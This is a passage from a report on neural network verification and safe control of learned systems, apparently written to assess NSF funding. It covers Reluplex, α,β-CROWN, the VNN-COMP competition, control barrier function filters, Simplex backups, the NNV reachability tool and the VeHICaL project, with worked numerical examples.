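Randomized smoothing works for networks of almost any size, but its guarantee covers a noisy version of the network and holds only with a stated confidence. Neural network verification analyzes the arithmetic inside the original network and, when it succeeds, gives a definite answer.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property. It takes a condition on the inputs, such as the limit ε on changes to each pixel of a scanned check, and a condition on the output. It then looks for either a proof that every input meeting the first condition leads to an output meeting the second, or a counterexample, which is an input for which this fails.

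Of the three core programs, FMitF was the natural home for this research, though several of the best-known results had other funders.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to check

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is easy to analyze. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, and there are fast, well-tested methods for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The trouble comes from the next step, in which the unit applies an activation function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

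ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so it is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. But n units have up to 2^n combinations, or about 10^90 for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth in the number of cases a solver has to search to these either-or choices.

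No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in all cases. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Suppose that q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so one unit can express "at least one of these three statements is true." A network can combine thousands of such clauses, and deciding whether its output can reach a certain value is the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be true together.

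This result is about the worst case. Networks trained for practical tasks are often much easier to analyze than networks built to encode a hard puzzle.

### Three methods on one small network

Consider a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation.

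The simplest method tracks the range of each number through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose. The method fails because it allows both units to output 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. If a unit's input z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

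ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Branch and bound instead divides the problem into cases. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and the second outputs at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the first outputs at most 1. In each case, the simple range calculation is enough to show that y ≤ 1.

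On harder problems the last two methods work best together. Take w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) over the same inputs. Its true maximum is 0.5, but the best bound that straight lines can give is 0.75, so they cannot prove that w ≤ 0.6. Splitting at x = 0 makes the proof possible. In the negative half, both units are off and w is 0. In the positive half, the first unit is on and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5, so w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The verifier does not have to split on the second unit. In a large network, good bounds can avoid many splits, and each split avoided can halve the remaining work.

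### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle neural networks designed for a serious practical use. Katz and colleagues tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The standard version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. For the prototype, researchers had replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

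Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could not rule out bad advice between the test points.

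Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, for example by outputting 0.5 when its input is 0, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after several repairs to that unit have failed. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others from their bounds.

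They checked ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total running time over all the networks for which Reluplex found an answer.

| Situation | Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft is distant and much slower | the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (lower is better) | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft is directly ahead (first version) | never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
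| Other aircraft is directly ahead (second version) | never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | always "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | not given |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample for 1 network | 11.1 hours |

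The counterexample in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also suggested this error, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

Running times depended heavily on the range of inputs a proof had to cover. In a robustness test around one input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice would not change if each value in the input moved by up to 0.01. Proving the same for movements of up to 0.1 took four hours.

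Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong, a weakness that later tools share to varying degrees. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks on the accumulated error but acknowledged that these did not guarantee correct results.

NSF does not appear to have funded Reluplex, since the paper's acknowledgments list a grant from Intel but no NSF award. NSF award 2211505 later helped fund work on version 2.0 of Marabou, Reluplex's successor.

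Verifiers have improved quickly since Reluplex. The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test, and the current set has 186 problems. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to solve. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but more probably comes from better methods.

### CROWN and the annual competition

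Most leading verifiers, including the best known, α,β-CROWN, build on linear relaxation. The original CROWN method, from 2018, starts with a formula for the output and works backward through the network, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, until only the inputs remain. The earlier proof that y ≤ 1 is a CROWN calculation on a network with one layer of ReLUs.

The α in α-CROWN is the slope of those lines, which can be adjusted to improve them. A ReLU whose input z may be positive or negative lies above every line αz with α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can use any slope in that range. In the small example, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives the lower bound y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the bound is y ≥ 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN adjusts thousands of these slopes with the same kind of gradient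 method that developers use to train networks. β-CROWN adds branch and bound by including the assumption that a unit is on or off when it calculates the bounds. Both methods run well on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools every year since 2020. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported a fourth consecutive win for the α,β-CROWN team, led by Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of test questions. By July 2026, the competition had grown to 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of questions.

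α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150, so one mistake canceled 15 successes.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, finished close behind with 3,108 answers, and it is not on the organizers' list of tools with incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. If other groups can repeat this, a shortage of expert programmers may no longer be much of an obstacle to building verifiers.

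The organizers also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with a standard attack and then attempts a proof using CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Attacking a network is still much easier than proving it safe, and the additional techniques in the best verifiers mostly help with proofs.

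Proofs also cost accuracy. One set of questions uses image classifiers that researchers trained specifically to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the better of the two labeled 57 percent of unaltered images correctly in one case and had a proof of robustness for 35 percent:

| CIFAR-10 classifier, changes up to 8/255 | Unaltered images correct | Correct under attack or with proof |
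|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% under attack |
| Training for verification, standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% with proof |
| Training for verification, wider network | 57.7% | 34.6% with proof |

A better attack could lower the 45.8 percent figure but, if the verifier's result is correct, not the 35.5 percent figure. However, a classifier that gets over 40 percent of ordinary images wrong would be useless for most products.

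In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Some of the test questions therefore have known answers. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. The organizers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

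Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the competition's computing in 2026. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge five NSF awards, along with the US Air Force, the defense research agency DARPA and Germany's main research funder. Three of the NSF award numbers (2220401, 2220418 and 2220426) are close together, as linked grants for a joint project often are, but Ladner and colleagues don't name any NSF program. The acknowledgments concern the competition and its report, so they are not evidence of who funded CROWN.

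### Three NSF awards

The clearest example of FMitF's support for this subject is award 2124039, to Tevfik Bultan and Yufei Ding at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). UCSB's *Bultan and Ding* (2021) gives the amount as $750,000 over four years, the most a research team could request from FMitF. The project aims to develop "quantitative" verification, which measures how robust a network is instead of only determining whether it is robust.

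*The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, a paper from the project, argues that real requirements are often not clear-cut and that developers need to compare networks by how nearly they meet a requirement. Suppose that two neural networks that read checks each misread at least one of the permitted alterations of a scan. An ordinary verifier would fail both, but a bank would much prefer a network that misreads a billionth of the alterations to one that misreads a tenth. According to the paper, random sampling can handle large networks but can't give a sound guarantee, while most formal methods give guarantees but don't measure how nearly a requirement is met, and struggle with networks of realistic size.

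This kind of measure is more useful for accidents than for attacks, because dirt on a scanner is unlikely to produce the one bad alteration in a billion, but a forger who searches for it might find it. This fits FMitF, which did not require applicants to describe an attacker.

The other two awards are CAREER grants from early 2023, just after the cutoff for the count of earlier work. Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois received one for research on reusing proofs. In *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable* (Seidlitz, 2023), he says that a company may need to run a verifier hundreds of thousands of times as it changes a network, and that the verifier "starts from scratch" each time. If a developer retrains a network and its weights barely change, most of the old proof should still be useful. Singh also said that the largest networks verifiers could handle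 had grown from a few hundred units to as many as a million in five years.

ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University received the other CAREER grant, for NeuralSAT, a verifier that uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. The verifier assumes that certain units are on or off and calculates bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If the assumptions lead to a contradiction, it identifies the ones responsible and records that combination. For example, once it has recorded that unit 3 can't be on while unit 7 is off, it skips every case with that combination.

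*ThanhVu Nguyen's Annotated NSF CAREER'23 Proposal*, the grant application he later published with comments, reported that a prototype was at least 10,000 times faster than Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks. It also warned that mature verifiers sometimes "prove" false properties, and proposed testing them for such errors and making NeuralSAT produce proofs that others could check. NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 competition with 2,637 answers. It also had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, the second-highest number in the competition.

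The NSF program that funds a project can depend on referrals between program officers as well as on the project's subject. Nguyen says he emailed a summary to one program officer, who suggested a second. The second referred him to a third, who took the proposal.

Neither Seidlitz nor Nguyen names the program that funded the two CAREER grants. Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF) is the most likely source for both, because it was CISE's usual program for research on software verification and funded other work of this kind. The National Science Foundation's *SHF* describes one such project, at Kansas State University, on verifying networks that control physical systems. The project's title begins with the program's initials. If SHF also funded the two CAREER grants, a total for SaTC, CPS and FMitF would miss all three projects.

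The CAREER grant to Nguyen is also some evidence for the workforce view. When he applied, he had spent almost ten years on other kinds of software analysis, had published only one short paper related to neural network verification and was on his last permitted attempt at a CAREER grant. He has since become one of the competition's organizers. NSF helped an experienced researcher change fields, although he had started work on the topic before he applied.

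### Whether verified networks are too small to matter

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are especially hard to verify. One set of questions in the competition uses two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. They have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and label only about 60 percent of the images correctly. Their designers made them small because a normal transformer would have been too hard to verify.

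However, parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of questions from 2026, though their time limits differed.

| Questions about | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated images of the road ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, short time limit | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
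| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The verifier did better on the road images than on the photographs, although some of the road networks were many times larger. The number of units that could be either on or off across the permitted inputs matters more than network size. A unit that stays on for all of those inputs needs no splitting. In their contribution to the competition, Li and Nguyen alter networks so that more units can switch, without changing what the networks compute, and the altered versions are harder to verify.

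This suggests designing networks to be easy to verify. Shoukry (2024) reports in *CAREER*, a poster on NSF award 2002405, that a special structure makes it possible to verify networks "with millions of parameters in few seconds." Such results are encouraging for engineers who can choose their own network, but they do little for language models, whose developers choose designs for performance and are unlikely to accept a much weaker model to get a proof.

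I don't think any of these replies solves the problem for frontier models. A language model has far more units than the networks in the competition, and a useful property would cover a huge variety of prompts rather than small changes to one image. Verification is more promising for small networks that do one important job, such as the aircraft prototype.

### Whether anyone can write the property

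Even an unlimited verifier would need a specification of what to prove. Shoukry's *CAREER*, another poster from the same project, lists among the reasons for the research the lack of widely accepted mathematical specifications for the behavior of AI agents.

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain that one source of difficulty is that a property should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but usually nobody can define that set exactly. For example, no formula picks out all the images that a person would read as a 7. Researchers therefore prove robustness in a small region around each of many known examples. An unusually written 7 may fall outside every region, and then none of the proofs applies to it.

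Experts can also write the wrong property. One of the ten properties for ACAS Xu was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers then decided this behavior was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which might have been to turn. Properties of single decisions also may not cover what happens over a whole flight. Bak (2024) shows two simulated encounters in which aircraft following ACAS Xu networks ended up in unsafe positions.

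Some tasks have a natural property to verify, including many done by small networks inside computer systems. For example, a database may use a network to estimate how many records match a search, so that it can plan the fastest way to find them. If the network estimates that about 5,000 customers are aged 30 to 40, it should not estimate fewer for ages 30 to 50. A verifier can check that the estimate never falls when the search gets wider, without anyone having to define a typical customer. The competition includes 11 networks of this general kind, for databases and video streaming, with up to 37 million parameters.

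These examples also have limits. One database design originally used several networks, with the first choosing which of the others to run. Few verifiers could handle that choice, so the researchers trained a single larger network as a replacement, and the proof covers that network rather than the original design. Cheng Tan of Northeastern University, who helped create the questions, described a three-way tradeoff between safety, accuracy and efficiency on a slide for FMitF's 2024 meeting. Tan (2024) was still looking for the "killer apps" of verified networks in real systems. He attended as an aspiring investigator, so the slide is not evidence that FMitF had funded him.

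Other researchers are working on languages for writing properties. Until recently, the standard one, VNN-LIB, could describe only one network at a time and had no formal definition of its grammar. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, stating the robustness property for one image takes a single line of mathematics but could take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write such properties briefly and apply them to a whole dataset. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express properties that compare several networks. An engineer could use it to check whether a compressed network always gives nearly the same answer as the original, which is useful even if nobody knows the right answer.

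Better languages help people who already know what they want to prove, but someone who wants to prove that a model is honest first needs a definition of honesty in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. The competition's published descriptions cover aircraft, power grids, malware and images, among other subjects, but none concerns deception or a badly chosen goal. Most of this research therefore fits the middle definition of safety-relevant work rather than the narrow one.

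The competition's problems most closely related to chatbots involve recognizing certain sentences. In half of them, a small network has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. The researchers write many variations of each question, use a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and find the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

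This turns a vague requirement about meaning into a property that a verifier can check, and the researchers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. But the proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. If a user phrases the question in a way nobody thought of, those numbers may fall outside the box.

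## Research on safe control with learned components

A proof about a neural network alone covers one decision at a time. In a control system, each decision moves the machine, and the movement changes the next input. Small errors can therefore shrink or grow over time, depending on both the machine and the network.

Suppose a learned controller keeps a car in the center of its lane. At each step, it commands a correction of 1.2 times the car's distance from the center. If the car moves exactly as commanded, an error of 10 cm to the left becomes 2 cm to the right, then 0.4 cm to the left, and soon disappears. If the tires respond twice as strongly, the error grows to 14 cm, then almost 20 cm, and reaches 54 cm after five steps. The controller is the same in both cases, so analyzing the network alone cannot show whether the car is safe.

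A controller and the machine it controls, which engineers call the "plant," form a "closed loop." Of the three core programs, CPS was the best fit for research on closed loops with a learned component. Researchers have three main ways to make these loops safe: a backup controller, a filter on commands, and a calculation of every state the system can reach.

### A trusted backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests using it in AI systems to combine a complex, error-prone component with a simple, formally verified backup. A switch selects which of the two has control. Engineers have to prove properties of only the backup and the switch, so the learned controller can be any size.

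The hard part is deciding when to switch. Imagine a car driving at 15 m/s toward a stopped truck, with a backup controller that simply brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

v²/(2 × 6) = 225/12 = 18.75 m

To stop 5 m short of the truck, the car has to start braking at a gap of at least 23.75 m. But if the switch checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, it has to act earlier, because the learned controller might accelerate until the next check. At 3 m/s², the car would cover another 1.5 m and reach 15.3 m/s, from which it needs 19.5 m to stop. The switch therefore has to hand over control at a gap of about 26 m.

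In general, the system must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover from the worst thing the learned controller could do before the next check. Amodei and colleagues mentioned a similar remedy for unsafe exploration in their 2016 research agenda.

Simplex has two drawbacks. A cautious switch may hand control to the backup in many situations that the learned controller would have handled well, and someone has to build a backup that works. Braking is usually a good backup for a car, but an airplane's backup has to keep it flying.

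### A filter for unsafe commands

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, which is a number h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy:

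dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The system may move toward the edge of the safe set but must slow down as it gets closer.

For example, let d be a robot's distance in meters from a fixed obstacle, and let u be the speed at which it approaches. The robot has to stay at least 5 m away, so h = d − 5. The gap shrinks at speed u, so dh/dt = −u. If α(h) = 0.5h, the rule becomes:

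u ≤ 0.5h

The table shows what happens if a learned controller always asks for 8 m/s.

| Gap d | h | Highest speed allowed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 20 | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 15 m | 10 | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 7 m | 2 | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(0.5t), where t is the time in seconds. The product changes at the rate (dh/dt + 0.5h)e^(0.5t), which the rule keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, and:

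h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−0.5t)

If the robot starts at 15 m, the gap is at least 8.7 m after two seconds and at least 5.07 m after ten. This minimum keeps approaching 5 m but never reaches it.

This proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. The result would hold for a badly trained network, a random number generator or a controller that an attacker had taken over, as long as each command goes through the filter.

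Ames and colleagues chose a rule between two extremes. Some earlier work required that h never decrease, so a robot 15 m away could never come any closer. Other methods restricted the system only at the edge of the safe set, so the robot could drive at 8 m/s until the gap was exactly 5 m and would then have to stop instantly. Ames and colleagues note that such methods make control commands change abruptly and can cause chattering, in which a controller switches rapidly back and forth.

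Real machines often have several commands, such as steering and braking. The filter then solves a small optimization problem called a quadratic program, which finds the safe combination closest to the one requested:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u₀ is the learned controller's command and u is the command the machine carries out. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies such a filter to a controller that smooths traffic but might not always keep a safe distance.

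Ames and colleagues set up their own program slightly differently, making safety a hard limit and performance a goal that can be relaxed when the two conflict. If a driver sets cruise control to a higher speed than that of the car in front, the program slows the car below the set speed to keep its distance. They tested the method in simulations of cruise control and lane keeping. Three CPS awards supported the research (1239055, 1239037 and 1239085).

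The robot example also assumes that speed can change immediately. A vehicle that follows the limit exactly has to brake at a rate of half its current speed per second. At 5 m/s that is an easy 2.5 m/s², but at 30 m/s it is 15 m/s², more than an ordinary car's brakes can manage. A practical filter has to account for braking limits, as Ames and colleagues did in their cruise control problem.

### When the filter's information is wrong

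The filter uses the measured gap, which may differ from the real one. If a sensor reads e meters too long, the rule the robot actually follows is:

u ≤ 0.5(d + e − 5)

The proof then guarantees only that the real gap stays at or above 5 − e. With an error of 2 m, a robot that is actually 7 m away may approach at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the gap can shrink toward 3 m. With an error of 6 m, the robot can hit the obstacle while its measured gap still looks safe.

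Engineers can allow for an error if they know how large it can be. If a robot must keep a gap of 5 m and its sensor is never off by more than 2 m, they can require a measured gap of 7 m. They can allow for delays in the same way, but the margin has to grow with speed. A reading that is one second old overstates the gap by 5 m if the robot is approaching at 5 m/s.

The model of the obstacle can also be wrong. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 2 m/s, the gap shrinks at u + 2, not u. A robot that stops 5 m away will still end up too close unless it backs up.

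A learned detector is a harder case because its errors may have no known maximum. If it misses a pedestrian, the filter has no distance to use and allows the full 8 m/s. A filter is therefore most useful when the network chooses the commands and a well-understood sensor, such as radar, measures the distance. If a network does both, the filter still protects against unsafe commands but not against detection errors.

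### Computing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible starting states and calculates the set of states the closed loop could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all those starting states over the period analyzed.

The calculation must track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the gap is between 14 and 16 m, the controller sets the speed to 0.5(d − 5), where d is the gap, and the robot drives at that speed for one second. The speed is then between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s. An analysis that kept only these two ranges would put the new gap between 14 − 5.5 = 8.5 m and 16 − 4.5 = 11.5 m. But a robot that starts farther away also drives faster, so the new gap is actually between 9.5 and 10.5 m. After five one-second steps, the actual range is about 6 cm wide, but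 the analysis with separate ranges gives a width of about 15 m.

Star sets avoid this problem by describing all the quantities with shared variables. In the example:

d = 15 + a and u = 5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1

The new gap is d − u = 10 + 0.5a, which gives the correct range. A general star set consists of a central point plus multiples of several directions, with linear limits on the multiples.

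The Neural Network Verification tool (NNV), from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets to analyze networks and the machines they control. FMitF award 1918450 helped fund it, as did DARPA, the US Air Force and an award from Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF).

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested the tool on a learned cruise control system. They trained a network with five layers of 20 units, which gave a new command every 0.1 seconds. The car with this controller started at 30 to 30.5 m/s, between 59 and 62 m behind another car, which braked at 5 m/s². The controlled car had to keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 m at 30 m/s. They checked whether it kept this gap for five seconds after the car in front started to brake.

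| Starting speed of the car in front | Simple model of the cars | Model with slight friction |
|---|---|---|
| 27–30 m/s | safe | unsafe |
| 24–27 m/s | unsafe | unsafe |

"Unsafe" here means that the gap became shorter than the rule allows, with or without a crash. If its approximate method could not prove a case safe, NNV ran up to 1,000 random simulations and reported "unsafe" only if one broke the rule.

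Tran and colleagues called the results with friction surprising. At 30 m/s, the friction changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², less than 1 percent of the front car's braking. They had trained the network on the simple model and concluded that controllers trained in simulation may fail in real systems, because simulations never match the machine exactly. But such a small change also suggests that the controller had little margin to begin with, or that some other difference between the two models mattered.

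This experiment was a calculation on two models of the cars, so a "safe" result is only as reliable as the model used. It is still more informative than a proof about the network alone, which would have given the same answer with and without friction. Each one-meter-per-second band of speeds took between 278 and 372 seconds to analyze with the friction model and between 9 and 19 seconds with the simple model.

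*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which can also analyze networks whose weights change slightly. Chips in cars and drones may round a network's weights to save memory, and a proof about the original network may not cover the rounded copy. In a test with changes of up to 0.2 percent in one layer of a digit classifier, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their correct labels, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

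### VeHICaL

The CPS program gave a Frontier award to Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems (VeHICaL), a project on machines that share control with people. The award totaled $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016).

As with other joint projects, NSF issued several awards. Berkeley's was for $3.59 million, which leaves about $1 million for Caltech and the University of North Carolina. All the records list a start date of September 2016. The end date is August 2021 in the Caltech record (NSF's *VeHICaL*), August 2022 in the Berkeley record, and August 2023 in a later project slide by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues (*VeHICaL*). The project probably received extensions.

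People make closed loops harder to analyze because no equation predicts what a driver will do. Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *VeHICaL*, a set of slides about the first three years, describe robots that estimate how far to trust their own predictions of human behavior. The model gives each action a probability in proportion to:

e^(βQ)

Q measures how well an action serves the person's presumed goal, and β is the robot's confidence in the model. Suppose a pedestrian can walk straight on or turn, and Q is higher by 1 for walking straight on. With β = 3, the robot assigns that choice a probability of 95 percent. If the pedestrian then does something unexpected, the robot lowers β. At β = 0.3, the probability is only 57 percent, so the robot has to leave room for both paths. The team tested this method of avoiding collisions with people in a large simulation and on real robots, but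 the slides give no figures for either test.

Other VeHICaL research let a self-driving car learn about a human driver through its own actions. For example, the car could edge toward the next lane to find out whether the driver there was paying attention. The team also found that people who supervise robots differ in what they consider safe. When a robot avoided obstacles using a safe set learned from its supervisor, the supervisor was less likely to think, wrongly, that the robot had failed to detect one.

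The project also produced software for finding failures in simulation. Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic scenes with random variations, such as a broken-down car at different distances behind a row of cones. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, searches those variations for cases where a self-driving car breaks a stated rule. The failures can then serve as training data. A third tool, SOTER, is a framework for building run-time safety checks into robots.

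By 2019, the team was working with the motoring organization AAA and the electronics company LG on test scenarios for self-driving cars. According to the slides, people who had trained on the project took jobs at universities such as Stanford and Princeton and at companies such as Waymo. This is modest evidence for the workforce view, although self-driving cars and advanced AI have fairly different safety problems.

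### "Toward Verified AI"

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* is the clearest link between CPS researchers and the AI safety field. Seshia and his co-authors wrote the first version in July 2016 for a workshop on safety and control for AI at Carnegie Mellon University. They cited the agenda by Amodei and colleagues and called their approach complementary to it. This supports the relabeling view, since at least some researchers with CPS funding saw AI safety as their subject years before SLES.

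The 2017 version acknowledges Berkeley's VeHICaL award, three other NSF grants, a graduate fellowship and TerraSwarm, a research center with industry and defense funding. But VeHICaL began in September 2016, so it can't have paid for the first version. The final article, "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence," appeared in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, according to CACM's video *Toward Verified AI* (2022), in which Seshia discusses it.

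Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. Learned components complicate all three. In busy city traffic, for example, it may be impossible to list all the relevant variables. A model that allows every conceivable behavior is not much help either, because the verifier will report failures caused by events that could never happen, such as every nearby car swerving at once.

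Seshia and colleagues recommend that the property to verify describe what the whole system should do, instead of what the network should do. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car stays at least a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to state without mentioning machine learning.

Seshia and colleagues recommended identifying the assumptions about the environment that a proof depends on and checking them while the system runs. A proof might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The self-driving car would continually measure the other car's braking and, if it exceeded that limit, switch to a backup or alert the driver. They reported success in simple cases but wrote that practical use would take more research. They also expected that full proofs before deployment would often be impossible for self-driving cars, so they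 recommended backups such as Simplex.

### Newer awards

Two CAREER awards continue this work. Both have "cyber-physical systems" in their titles, but CPS-VO's records do not list the program that funded either one.

NSF awarded the grant *Verified AI in Cyber-Physical Systems through Input Quantization* to Stanley Bak at Stony Brook. He plans to replace learned components with approximations that perform about as well but are easier to verify. Quantizing an input means rounding it to one of a limited number of values. If a controller's only inputs were a gap of 0 to 100 meters and a speed of 0 to 40 m/s, both rounded to whole numbers, there would be 4,141 combinations, and an engineer could check every one. Checking them all gets much harder with more inputs. According to the abstract, working 99.9 percent of the time may not be enough for a physical system. At that rate, a controller that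 makes ten decisions a second could make a bad one every 100 seconds.

NSF's grant *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* funds Ivan Ruchkin at the University of Florida to identify the assumptions behind a safety guarantee, test them before and during use, and help the system recover when one turns out to be false. He will evaluate the methods on small self-driving race cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic. The abstract explicitly mentions distribution shift, a subject that was hard to place in the older programs.

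The table lists the awards in this area, including the SHF project at Kansas State University, and the program behind each one.

| Award | Subject | Program | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1239055, 1239037, 1239085 | control barrier functions | CPS | not given |
| 1545126, 1544714, 1544924 | VeHICaL | CPS (Frontier) | from September 2016 |
| 1918450 | NNV | FMitF | not given |
| 2008957 | machines controlled by neural networks | SHF | 2020–2024 |
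| 2237229 | approximations that are easier to verify | CAREER, program not named | 2023–2028 |
| 2440920 | assumptions behind safety guarantees | CAREER, program not named | 2025–2030 |

### Beyond systems with known physics

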